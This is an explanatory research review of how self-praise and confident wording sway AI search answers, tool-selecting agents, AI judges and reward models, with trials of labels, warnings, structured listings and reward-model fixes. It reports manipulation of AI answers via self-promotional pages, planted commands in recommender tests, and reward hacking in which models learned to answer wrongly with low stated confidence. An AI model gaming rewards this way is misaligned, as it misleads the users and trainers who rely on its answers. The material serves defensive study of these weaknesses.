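A citation doesn't help a company much if the answer recommends another company. *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors* (June 2026), by Ray, who advises companies on search, examined how often this happens in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. On April 15, May 15 and June 8, Ray collected the answers to 100 queries for the best business software of a given type. About 80 of the queries produced an AI Overview.

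The answers cited 323 lists in which a company promoted itself, and 224 of them (69%) came from companies that the answer didn't recommend. For "best project management software", Google cited lists by Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis and Kanbanchi, but recommended Asana, Monday, ClickUp and Notion. All four recommended products appeared on the lists as competitors.

Ray suggests that a company's list can act as a vote for its competitors. These answers can't show whether this happens, because Asana and Monday are well-known products that appear on many lists, and Google might have recommended them without the four lists it cited.

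The 69% also can't show whether publishing a list helps a company, hurts it or has no effect, unless we know how often Google would have recommended each company without its list. To use invented figures, suppose 40 of every 100 cited lists come from famous companies that Google would recommend 70% of the time anyway, and 60 come from obscure companies that it would recommend 5% of the time. Even if the lists have no effect, Google will recommend 28 + 3 = 31 of the publishers and leave out 69. But if Google would never have recommended the obscure companies without their lists, the same 31 recommendations would mean that the lists had helped.

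Ray found that the recommended companies tended to have more links from other websites and more mentions in AI answers. This fits the idea that reputation matters more than self-praise. However, Ray compared these measures for only a few queries, and mentions in AI answers partly result from the preference they are supposed to explain.

### An experiment on live services

*Self-Promotional Content Works* (Makosiewicz, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of publishing a page. Makosiewicz, who also works at Ahrefs, and colleagues published 34 pages on five websites, including lists, reviews and opinion pieces. Some pages promoted Ahrefs Evolve, the company's new conference, and others promoted its established software. The team tracked 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot between February 7 and May 31, 2026. The first pages went online on February 13.

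The analysis focused on combinations of assistant and query where the brand hadn't appeared before the pages went online. The conference later appeared in 72 of these combinations, and 82% of the new mentions were in answers that cited one of the pages. For new mentions of Ahrefs in answers about software, the share was only 6%. The assistants already had many other sources about the company.

The next table shows how often the answers left out the brand when they used one of the pages. An assistant sometimes retrieved a page without citing it.

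| How the assistant used the page | Left out the conference | Left out Ahrefs |
|---|---|---|
| Cited it | 43% | 11% |
| Retrieved but didn't cite it | 74% | 15% |

As in Ray's data, an assistant could use a promotional page and recommend only the competitors it listed.

Results also differed between assistants. The conference appeared in almost none of Copilot's answers before the pages went online, but in 39% in March and 65% in May. It never appeared in ChatGPT's answers to the same query. Across all four assistants, the conference appeared in 66.4% of answers about the best SEO (search engine optimization) conferences but in 15.8% of answers about the best marketing conferences, a broader category with more competitors.

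These results are good evidence that publishing pages helped the conference, mainly because so many of the new mentions cited those pages. But the experiment had no comparison group, such as a similar new conference without promotional pages, and its baseline lasted only six days. If an assistant gives one answer a day and names a brand in 10% of its answers, the brand will go unnamed for all six days about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 53%). So some of the new mentions may have occurred by chance, especially for the established software.

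The experiment also didn't vary the pages' wording. An assistant can't recommend a new conference without knowing that it exists. The pages supplied this information along with praise, so a neutral announcement might have worked just as well.

### How search companies have responded

Google seems to have acted against sites that published many self-promoting lists. Ray analyzed more than 40 sites whose traffic from ordinary Google search began to fall around January 20, 2026. Some had published hundreds or thousands of articles in which they ranked themselves first. Most had also used other tactics that Google might treat as spam, such as publishing AI-written pages in bulk, so the lists may not be the main reason their traffic fell.

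Ray also believes that Google changed its AI Overviews to stop recommending many of the companies that promote themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. Ray inferred the change from the answers, not from an announcement by Google. The earliest answers in the analysis date from April, and without comparable answers from before the supposed change, we can't tell whether Google used to recommend these companies more often.

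Wells found no sustained fall in citations of self-promoting lists between December and February, even after the traffic losses in January. For Google's AI Mode, the share fell slightly in February, but Wells treats the drop as normal variation. These results don't contradict Ray, because Google could keep citing the lists while recommending their publishers less often.

Some AI answers now warn users about self-promotion. When Ray asked Google about the best SEO experts, its AI Overview described the industry as "saturated with self-proclaimed experts". Claude often gave a similar warning. Both examples concern a field known for gaming search results, so other kinds of queries may not produce such warnings.

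The press has also criticized the tactic. Ray lists a BBC article, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI - and it only took 20 minutes*, among the reports that exposed how well it worked. Shopify appears to have removed some of its lists, according to Ray.

### Why citation counts cannot isolate confident wording

A page called "Best Ecommerce Software 2026" praises its publisher, and its title also closely matches what people search for. This match helps a search engine find the page and may lead the model to treat it as relevant. Wan and colleagues showed that just adding a statement to a text that it is about the question can make a model more likely to accept the text.

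The page is also likely to be recent. Allsopp found that 79.1% of the cited lists with clear dates were created or updated in 2025. This alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT prefers recent pages, because Allsopp didn't report how many of the lists ChatGPT didn't cite were equally recent. But Martinez describes a controlled experiment with 252,000 trials in which recent dates and explicit prices affected which page a model cited first.

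The list format is also useful because it names several products and describes what each is good for, so a model can use one page to support several recommendations. The model might ignore the publisher's claim to be the best and still cite the page for its descriptions of competitors. Ray's examples fit this explanation.

Famous companies can publish many lists and also receive praise from other sites. If an answer recommends Shopify and cites Shopify's list, the company's reputation could explain both the recommendation and the citation.

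A better test would use pairs of new web pages for little-known products. Both pages would have the same facts, competitors, format and date, but only one would call its publisher's product the best. Researchers would assign the praise at random and record separately whether each AI search service retrieved the page, cited it and recommended the product. They would also need to repeat the queries over several weeks, because the sources these services use change quickly. In one study that Martinez reviews, only 18% of the pages used by Google's AI Overviews were still being used two months later.

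## Trials of warnings, labels and structured listings

Providers control what their listings say, but a registry can label or rearrange those listings, and whoever runs the model can add a warning or a second check. These remedies are easy to try because they leave the model unchanged. Their results are harder to compare, because some researchers counted how often a model picked the promoted option and others counted how often it picked the right one.

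### A label on the listing and a warning to the agent

In Wang's exploratory experiments, five models chose between a sales-heavy listing and a neutral listing for the same tool. Wang tried three kinds of notice: a "Sponsored" label on the sales-heavy listing, a three-star "commercial partner" rating, and a warning in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that some tools were commercial partners. The table shows how often each model chose the sales-heavy listing without a notice, and by how many percentage points each notice changed that share.

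| Model | No notice | "Sponsored" label | Three-star partner rating | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | −3 | −13 | +1 |
| o4-mini | 99% | −34 | −42 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | −26 | −32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | −27 | −13 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | −29 | −15 | −12 |

The label reduced picks by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. The warning had a detectable effect only on Claude.

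In the three models that started near 100%, the warning may have weakened the preference without changing many choices. Halving the odds would lower a 99% share only to 98%. It would lower nano's share from 85% to 74%, but nano's share didn't fall.

The two tools did the same job, so a model with no preference would choose each half the time. Even with the label, four models chose the sales-heavy listing in more than half of trials. Claude's share fell to 34%, so it now avoided an equally good tool. These results come from only three kinds of consumer task. When Wang resampled whole tasks instead of single trials, several of the effects, including the label's effect on Claude, were no longer clearly different from zero.

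A "Sponsored" label also means only that someone paid for promotion. Most providers who praise their own tools haven't paid the registry, so an honest registry couldn't put the label on their listings.

### Moving limits into separate fields

A registry can instead change the format of every listing. Wang tested this in a preregistered experiment in which one tool couldn't do the job and had stacked praise. The experiment measured how often the model picked the suitable tool, with the listings in one of three formats:

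- In prose, the praise, the tool's function and its limit ran together in one paragraph.
- In fields with sales text, the listing had separate entries for "Function" and "Capability limit", and the praise moved to a third entry, "Provider description".
- In fields only, the registry left out the provider's description.

Limits on region or language again caused no errors. When the limit was a number, nano picked the suitable tool in 49% of trials with prose, 75% with fields and sales text, and 88% with fields only. The figures for mini were 89%, 87% and 100%.

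The last format both separates the facts and removes the praise, so the rise from 49% to 88% combines the effects of two changes. To tell these effects apart, Wang added results from the earlier conflict trials, which used the same prose listings without praise. The next table shows how often each model picked the suitable tool. Mini's figures cover only the two kinds of task it ran in both experiments.

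| Model and format | No praise | Praise on the unsuitable tool | Effect of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, prose | 84% | 49% | −35 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano, fields | 88% | 75% | −13 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prose | 100% | 79% | −21 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, fields | 100% | 75% | −25 points |

Fields added about 26 points for nano when the unsuitable tool had praise, but only about 3 when neither listing did. They therefore reduced the effect of praise by 22.5 points (uncertainty range 14 to 31). If fields had helped mainly by making numbers easier to read, they should have helped in both cases.

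Without sales text, mini made no mistakes with either fields or prose. With sales text, it did slightly worse with fields than with prose, though the difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of its errors came from the web search task. In that task, with fields and sales text, it picked the suitable tool in exactly half of the trials, and Wang's figures for list order imply that it picked whichever tool came second.

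Nano's results also varied by task. Removing the sales text from the fields raised its score from 55% to 100% in web search but didn't help in the email task, where it already scored 98%. In the file task, nano still picked the tool with the 5 MB limit in 30% of trials with fields only. Wang suggests that registries should state limits in the units that tasks use, so that models don't have to compare megabytes with gigabytes.

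Fields also made nano less dependent on list order. Its score differed by 71 points in prose depending on whether the suitable tool was listed first or second, and by 20 points with fields only. On the held-out tasks, nano's score rose from 69% in prose to 94% with fields only, and mini made no mistakes in any format.

Structuring a listing can by itself strengthen a cue that stays in it. The claim of 10,000 customers offset a 2.0% higher price when Buecheler and colleagues gave Jev the product cards as text, and a 10.8% higher price when they gave it the cards as structured data.

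Registries would also have to verify the fields. The provider of the email tool that accepts 3 recipients could enter "500" as the limit, and an agent that relies on fields would then choose the tool more confidently. Wang recommends using fields, hiding sales text and randomizing list order, but didn't test verification or a full registry that combined these changes.

If every listing for the same function looked alike and the order were random, each of N equal tools would get 1/N of the calls whatever its provider wrote, so providers would have no incentive to praise their tools. But they would then gain more from stating false limits. The registry should also choose the field names, since Li and colleagues found that using "recipient_id" instead of "to" was enough to drive agents away from a tool.

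### Choosing at random among suitable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues took the final choice of tool away from the model. In their method, a small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list of tools and returns only those that can do the job. A program then picks one of these at random, and the agent uses it.

They first tested the filter on 1,000 requests, each with eight tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable. But it also dropped 11% of the suitable tools, and 23% when only two were suitable.

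With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, the method spread calls much more evenly. The proportion of calls that would have to move to other tools to give each tool an equal share fell from about 34% to 11%. The same measure for positions in the list fell from 42% to 8%, and the average of the two fell from 38.0% to 9.4%. Simpler changes did much less. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2 lowered its average only from about 35.0% to 28.5%, and rewording its system prompt changed which tools it favored without removing the bias.

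The method requires an extra model call for each request. It also treats every suitable tool as equally good. If one of five suitable tools is much faster or cheaper than the others, the user gets it only a fifth of the time. These drawbacks are acceptable when the listings differ only in praise, but serious when they describe real differences in quality.

Blankenstein and colleagues measured how evenly the calls were spread, but not how the filter handles an unsuitable tool whose description praises it. The filter is a language model that reads what providers write, so it too might overlook a limit of 5 results when the description also claims the tool is the best. Random choice also gives providers a new incentive to list the same tool more than once. A provider with four rivals could list its tool five times under different names and receive five ninths of the calls instead of one fifth.

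### Warning a judge or asking it to check itself

Random choice is no use to an AI judge, which has to find the better answer. Yin and colleagues tested three ways to help judges resist wrong answers with invented citations:

- An advance warning describes the bias in the prompt before the judge chooses.
- In self-review, the judge reads its own verdict, writes an analysis of whether the bias influenced it, and then decides again.
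- A trained detector, a separate model called RBD-8B, writes that analysis instead of the judge.

The outcome was the share of verdicts that picked the right answer.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Advance warning | Self-review | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

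The standard prompt already instructed the judge to avoid "any potential bias", so a general request for objectivity wasn't enough. The warning named authority bias, stated that fake citations and jargon don't make an answer more correct, and instructed the judge to ignore whether an answer had references.

Accuracy had less room to improve with assertive wording. The warning raised it from 92.4% to 96.0% in gpt-oss-120b and from 92.8% to 96.4% in Gemma 4, while Claude stayed at 99.0%. Self-review gave almost the same results.

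The citation test always attached the citation to the wrong answer, so some of the gain from the warning may come from judges rejecting any answer that cites a source.

Warnings didn't help with every bias. When the wrong answers to math problems had more professional formatting, a warning about formatting slightly lowered accuracy in all three judges, while self-review raised it. Self-review improved on the standard prompt in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, but it needs extra model calls.

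The detector was trained on examples of four biases: order, length, majority opinion and emotional tone. Yin and colleagues tested it in each of the three judges on three new biases: citations, assertive wording and formatting. It lowered accuracy in five of these nine cases, but only by 1.0 to 2.6 points, and with 500 questions per case, one point is five verdicts. It raised accuracy on citations in all three judges. Yin and colleagues say a version trained on the new biases would probably do better, so the result is evidence against relying on a detector for biases it wasn't trained on, but weaker evidence against trained detectors in general.

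### Why self-review corrected fewer citation errors

With the standard prompt, Claude got 106 of the 500 citation questions wrong. The advance warning corrected 62 of these errors and self-review corrected 28. The accuracy figures imply that the warning also changed about three correct verdicts to wrong ones and self-review changed none, so self-review gained less only because it corrected fewer errors.

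Self-review failed because the model checked whether the verdict was biased instead of whether the chosen answer was true. In the question about Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper, Claude noted in its review that the paper was fraudulent and hadn't confirmed any link. But it concluded that the judge had probably chosen the answer citing the paper for its relevance, not its authority, so it found no bias and left the wrong verdict in place. According to Yin and colleagues, this was the typical failure.

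The instructions made this outcome more likely because they told the reviewer to report bias only on clear, specific evidence and to answer "No" in ambiguous cases. Most cases are ambiguous, since a model can rarely prove why it made a choice. The advance warning avoids this problem by telling the judge how to choose, so the judge doesn't have to work out its own motives. Asking the reviewer whether the chosen answer is true might correct more errors, but Yin and colleagues didn't test this.

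Another possible explanation is that Claude favored its own verdict. Yin and colleagues tested this by telling Claude that a different model had made the verdict, which changed its accuracy on citations by only 0.4 points. Naming the bias had a larger effect, with accuracy at 84.4% when the reviewer looked for authority bias and 80.8% when it looked for "any systematic bias".

### Why warnings helped judges more than tool-choosing agents

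Wang's warning affected one model in five, while Yin and colleagues' warning about citations helped all three judges. The warnings differed in content, and only the judges' task had a right answer. The next table adds two tests. Kharchenko and colleagues tried to stop models from penalizing hedges in job interviews, and *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* tested a warning with GPT-4o.

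| Test | What the warning said | Was one option known to be better? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, tools | Some tools are commercial partners | No | Fewer promoted picks in one of five models |
| Kharchenko and colleagues, interviews | Rate equally strong answers the same, hedged or not | No | Average rating gap fell from 0.67 to 0.60 |
| Yin and colleagues, factual answers | Ignore citations and judge the facts | Yes | Accuracy rose by 12 to 24 points |
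| *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, papers, products and applicants | Check experts' claims, and don't follow popularity or brands | Yes | Smaller loss of accuracy in all nine cases |

The last test shows that warnings can also help a model choose products or applicants. GPT-4o picked from a small set of options in which one met every criterion and the others fell slightly short. In six cases, a weaker option had a cue such as an expert's endorsement, a famous brand or a claim of popularity. These cues lowered accuracy by an average of 10.8 points without the warning and 4.0 points with it. The other three cases involved planted commands, such as an order to ignore the other candidates.

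The pattern fits the idea that a warning works when the model has a better basis for its choice. A judge model told to ignore citations can still use its factual knowledge. An agent warned about the sales text for one of two identical tools has no other basis for choosing between them, and ignoring the warning doesn't lead to a worse choice because the tools are the same.

Wording probably matters as well. Wang's warning left out which tools were partners, what was wrong with their descriptions and what the agent should do about it. The "Sponsored" label identified the tool and worked on four of the same five models with the same listings. But Kharchenko and colleagues' instruction was specific and still had little effect, which suggests that precise wording isn't enough without a clear standard of quality. The tests also used different models, so none of this is conclusive. Adding a warning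 like Yin and colleagues' to Wang's trials, both with equal tools and with an unsuitable one, would separate the two explanations.

Telling a model what to rely on can work better than telling it what to ignore. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a thirty-token user request stopped all twelve models tested from favoring sponsored products, except where the sponsored product was harmful. The study did not test self-praise.

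Allouah and colleagues gave a shopping agent both kinds of instruction. Their September 2025 estimates imply that an "Overall Pick" label would raise a product's share from 10% to about 50% under the ordinary prompt, but only to about 13% when the agent was told to ignore position and put price first. Telling it only to ignore position reduced the advantage of the top row but didn't remove it. The instruction about price also made the agent pay less attention to ratings, which would suit a bargain hunter better than someone who wanted the best product. A rating 0.1 stars higher would raise a 10% share to about 16% under the ordinary prompt, but only to 11% when price came first.

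## Reward models and training that counts checkable facts

Labels, warnings and filters work around a model's preferences, but changing those preferences takes training. Training may also cause some of the preference for confident wording. After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to write answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores hedged answers too low, the language model will learn to stop hedging.

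### How human choices become a score

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and have people pick the better one. The reward model r learns to give the preferred answer a higher score by minimizing a loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person would pick the first answer. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, this probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

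The loss depends on which answer people picked, but not on why. If people pick the unhedged answer in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores that answer about 0.2 points higher, which is log(0.55 / 0.45).

Training a language model with these scores can turn human raters' slight preference for confident answers into a strong preference in the model. A common method maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the model's original behavior. The best policy under this method multiplies the original odds of writing one answer instead of another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. In an invented example where β is 0.1 and the confident answer's reward is 0.2 higher, the odds of writing it are multiplied by about 7.4, so a model that originally hedged half of these answers would hedge only 12% of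 them.

### Reward models penalize doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* tested an open reward model from the group OpenAssistant in 2023. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities and the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged a score of 4.03, openings with certainty markers 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. The model therefore did not reward added confidence, since certainty markers also lowered the score, though less than hedges did.

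The human choices used to train this reward model follow a similar pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and certainty markers appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts less often than either plain texts or those with certainty markers. This doesn't prove that the raters were biased, because they may have rejected some hedged texts for their errors. *Wrong with Confidence* found that hedged answers are wrong more often.

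The study also compared language models before and after training on human preferences. Before this training, the models used more hedges than certainty markers, and afterward they used more certainty markers than hedges. Readers relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with certainty markers. A model can therefore sound certain just by dropping its hedges.

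A model can also state its confidence as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that models trained on human preferences mostly reported high confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the scale. To look for a cause, they took two copies of the same answer and added a confidence level of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher confidence level, even when people had rejected the answer. The test included no copy without a confidence level, so it can't show whether the reward models rewarded high confidence or penalized low confidence.

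Fein and colleagues tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones on multiple-choice questions about math, general knowledge and other subjects. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some of the answers. Overall, all five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was an AllenAI model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on one set.

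When the researchers hedged the right answer and left the wrong one direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The fall was smallest in the OpenAssistant model, at 9.4 points, and ranged from 22.6 to 30.6 points in the newer models. The models had ranked more of the right answers first when those answers were direct, so a lack of knowledge can't explain these losses.

Newer reward models are less easily misled by assertive wording. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of bias, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. To test for assertiveness bias, they had a model rewrite the worse answer to sound more confident and the better one to sound less so, then measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. It was 68.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to judge, and 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

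It was also only 7.0% and 6.3% for Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B, two of the reward models in Fein and colleagues' study. In that study, hedging the right answer lowered the two models' accuracy by 23.1 and 27.1 points. This supports the idea that reward models penalize doubt more than they reward confidence. But the tests also used different kinds of answers. The hedge made up much of a one-line answer in Fein and colleagues' test, while JudgeBiasBench uses general chatbot answers, in which the wording may matter less.

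### The missing link to tool and product choices

These results don't explain why agents choose tools and products whose descriptions praise them. The reward models scored answers to questions, not listings, and a model can learn to write without hedges without learning to favor other people's confident text. Tool listings also rarely contain hedges, and calling a tool "world-class" expresses praise, while "I am certain" expresses certainty.

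Researchers could test this directly by giving the same language model matched listings before and after training with a reward model. If praise had a larger effect afterward, that training would be a likely cause. If the effect were already as large beforehand, the preference would more likely come from the text the model first learned from. Researchers could also replace the reward model with one that doesn't penalize hedging and see whether the effect of praise shrinks.

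### Rewarding confidence only when it is justified

Leng and colleagues developed two ways to stop rewarding unjustified confidence. One retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer with high and low confidence scores:

loss = −log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the answer that people chose, and the second to prefer low confidence on the answer they rejected.

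The other method leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores while the language model trains:

reward = q + 2(q − a)(s − 0.5)

Here q is the answer's score without the confidence statement, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If q is 3 and a is 2, a confidence of 0.9 raises the reward to 3.8 and a confidence of 0.1 lowers it to 2.2. If q is only 1, a confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.1 gives 1.8, so the language model earns more by stating low confidence.

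Both methods brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. On grade-school math, the first method reduced Llama 3 8B's average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points compared with standard training, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

However, neither method checks whether an answer is true. If both answers in a pair are wrong, the first method still teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on the one people liked better. The second method gives an answer extra reward for high confidence even when its score is inflated.

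When a program can check the answer, the reward can depend on correctness instead. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes rewards of this kind. In one example, a model that states confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If it has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.49 when it states 70% confidence and 0.40 when it states 100%. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.7 whatever confidence the model stated, so the model would have no reason to admit doubt.

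A badly designed reward can encourage wrong answers. Suppose a model gets a reward of −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is its stated confidence. A model that has a 70% chance of being right and says so averages −0.21, but one that deliberately answers wrongly and states almost no confidence gets nearly 0. Tan and colleagues found that models learned to do this on some questions.

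### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues corrected the penalty on hedging without retraining the reward model. Before such a model gives a score, it represents the answer internally as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that represents hedging. They then removed this direction from each new answer:

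h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the answer points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of this to remove. An α of 1 removes all of it.

If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, the correction changes it as follows:

r_new = r − α(p · h)(w · p)

In an invented example, a direct answer scores 2 and has p · h = 0, while its hedged version scores 0.5 and has p · h = 3. If w · p is −0.5 and α is 1, the correction adds 1.5 points to the hedged version and nothing to the direct one, so both score 2.

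The next table shows the results before and after the correction, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Prefers a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one | Prefers a hedged right answer to a direct wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |
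| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |

The correction almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. It also left the models' average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, at 70.1%.

But the correction made the models worse at preferring a direct right answer to a hedged one. When the three Skywork models could identify the right answer, they preferred its direct version in 91% to 100% of cases before the correction and 56% to 74% afterward, depending on the model and question set. A language model trained with the corrected scores might therefore sometimes be rewarded for hedging an answer it knows. When the corrected models couldn't identify the right answer, they preferred its direct version in 23% to 61% of cases, so they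 did favor hedging more when they knew less.

Removing too much can also destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to right answers and checked whether the reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with an α of 1, but fell to 0.01 with an α of 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, an α of 1 already lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

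Some developers have to discourage hedging instead. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, reduces the reward for captions with too many hedges because a model could otherwise game its judge by hedging systematically. A typical caption can contain one to three hedges without penalty.

### Training on wrong answers that sound right

Zhou and colleagues used their 12 kinds of bias to train judges as well as to test them. They started with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers, then had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers with subtle errors and a misleading cue, such as an assertive tone. GPT-4o also checked that the original better answer was still better, and this check removed 11.9% of the new examples.

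They trained judges that write text by rewarding correct verdicts. For judges that return only a score, they used a loss that compares the better answer with all the worse ones at once:

loss = −log [e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + the sum of e^(s/τ) over the worse answers)]

Here s₊ is the better answer's score, s is the score of each worse answer, and τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences between scores. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B with this loss and with a standard pairwise loss. Assertiveness is one of nine kinds of bias that the cues cover.

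| Loss and training data | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | Right verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary pairs | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Pairwise, with misleading wrong answers | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| All answers at once, ordinary pairs | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |
| All answers at once, with misleading wrong answers | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the misleading answers, and much less came from the choice of loss. But on JudgeBench, a separate test, accuracy with the new loss fell from 62.3% to 58.3% when the researchers added the misleading answers.

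The trained judges were more accurate with cues than without them, which suggests overcorrection. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well in both tests. The cue was on the worse answer in about four fifths of the test pairs, and in the extra training examples, cues such as assertiveness appeared only on wrong answers. The judges may therefore have learned to reject answers with these cues instead of looking for errors. A test with the cues on the better answers would show whether they did.

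Training on more misleading pairs isn't always better. For the judge that writes text, adding one misleading pair for every four ordinary pairs cut the share of right verdicts that became wrong from 20.7% to 10.8%. With equal numbers of misleading and ordinary pairs, that share was 11.9%, and accuracy on RMB, another general test, was 53.2%, down from 60.7% with the smaller amount.

### Pairs that change only the facts or only the wording

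Another approach teaches a reward model what should and shouldn't change a score. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) call their version Crome. They had a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite an answer to make one of them better or worse. They then used the usual pairwise loss to train the reward model to prefer the better version.

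They also added pairs that should tie, with a different loss:

tie loss = −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

Here d is the gap between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when d is 0, and rises to 1.13 when either answer leads by 2 points.

Srivastava and colleagues created ties between answers by matching pairs of existing answers with an unrelated question. Two answers about cooking are equally useless to someone asking about taxes, so a reward model that scores the longer or more polished one higher must be responding to something irrelevant. Paraphrasing an answer is a more obvious way to create a tie, but it may accidentally change the content.

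With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method that also added artificial pairs. Crome did better than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text, although the researchers hadn't trained it on those changes directly. These tests don't measure the effect of confident wording separately.

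In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly replaced the preferred answer during training with versions that changed only the wording, to make the tone, length or format more neutral. If this changed the reward model's preference or greatly narrowed or widened the gap in scores, they gave the original pair less weight, because the reward model seemed to be learning from the pair's style.

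*RightDiff* (2026) evaluated its method on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model values substance over style. On the hardest part of the benchmark, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. The smaller model had favored the wrong answers before the correction, and afterward it did no better than random guessing. Giving misleading pairs less weight reduces the harm they do but doesn't teach the model what to look for instead.

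### How this could work for tool choices

As of early December 2026, no published work seems to train shopping or tool-choosing agents on paired changes to a listing's facts and praise. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) trains reward models for tool-using agents, but its pairs contrast right and wrong actions, not different wordings of the same listing. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses versions of a question with and without an irrelevant cue, such as the tag "[CODE]", but it tests whether an agent calls a tool at all, not which listing it prefers.

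The same idea could apply to listings. In an invented example, a user wants to compress a 300 MB video, and a reward model scores the choice of tool A or tool B. Before training, the model adds 1 point for a sufficient file limit and 1.5 points for the phrase "world-class". The table shows A's score minus B's, so a positive number means that A scores higher.

| Tool A | Tool B | Right choice | Gap before training |
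|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MB limit | 50 MB limit | A | +1.0 |
| 500 MB limit | 50 MB limit, "world-class" | A | −0.5 |
| 500 MB limit, "world-class" | 50 MB limit | A | +2.5 |
| 50 MB limit | 500 MB limit | B | −1.0 |
| 500 MB limit, "world-class" | 500 MB limit | Tie | +1.5 |

After successful training, the gap should be the same in the first three rows, because moving the praise doesn't change which tool can do the job. It should reverse in the fourth row, where the tools have swapped limits, and be zero in the last.

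The praise has to appear equally often on suitable and unsuitable tools. Let f be the points for a sufficient limit and k the points for praise. One pair with praise on the suitable tool and one with praise on the unsuitable tool have a combined loss of:

loss = −log σ(f + k) − log σ(f − k)

For any f, this loss is lowest when k is 0. If the praise appeared only on unsuitable tools, the loss would be −log σ(f − k), which keeps falling as k becomes more negative. The model would then learn to penalize praise instead of ignoring it, and might reject a good tool because its listing said "world-class". The judges trained on the kinds of bias in JudgeBiasBench may have made a similar mistake.

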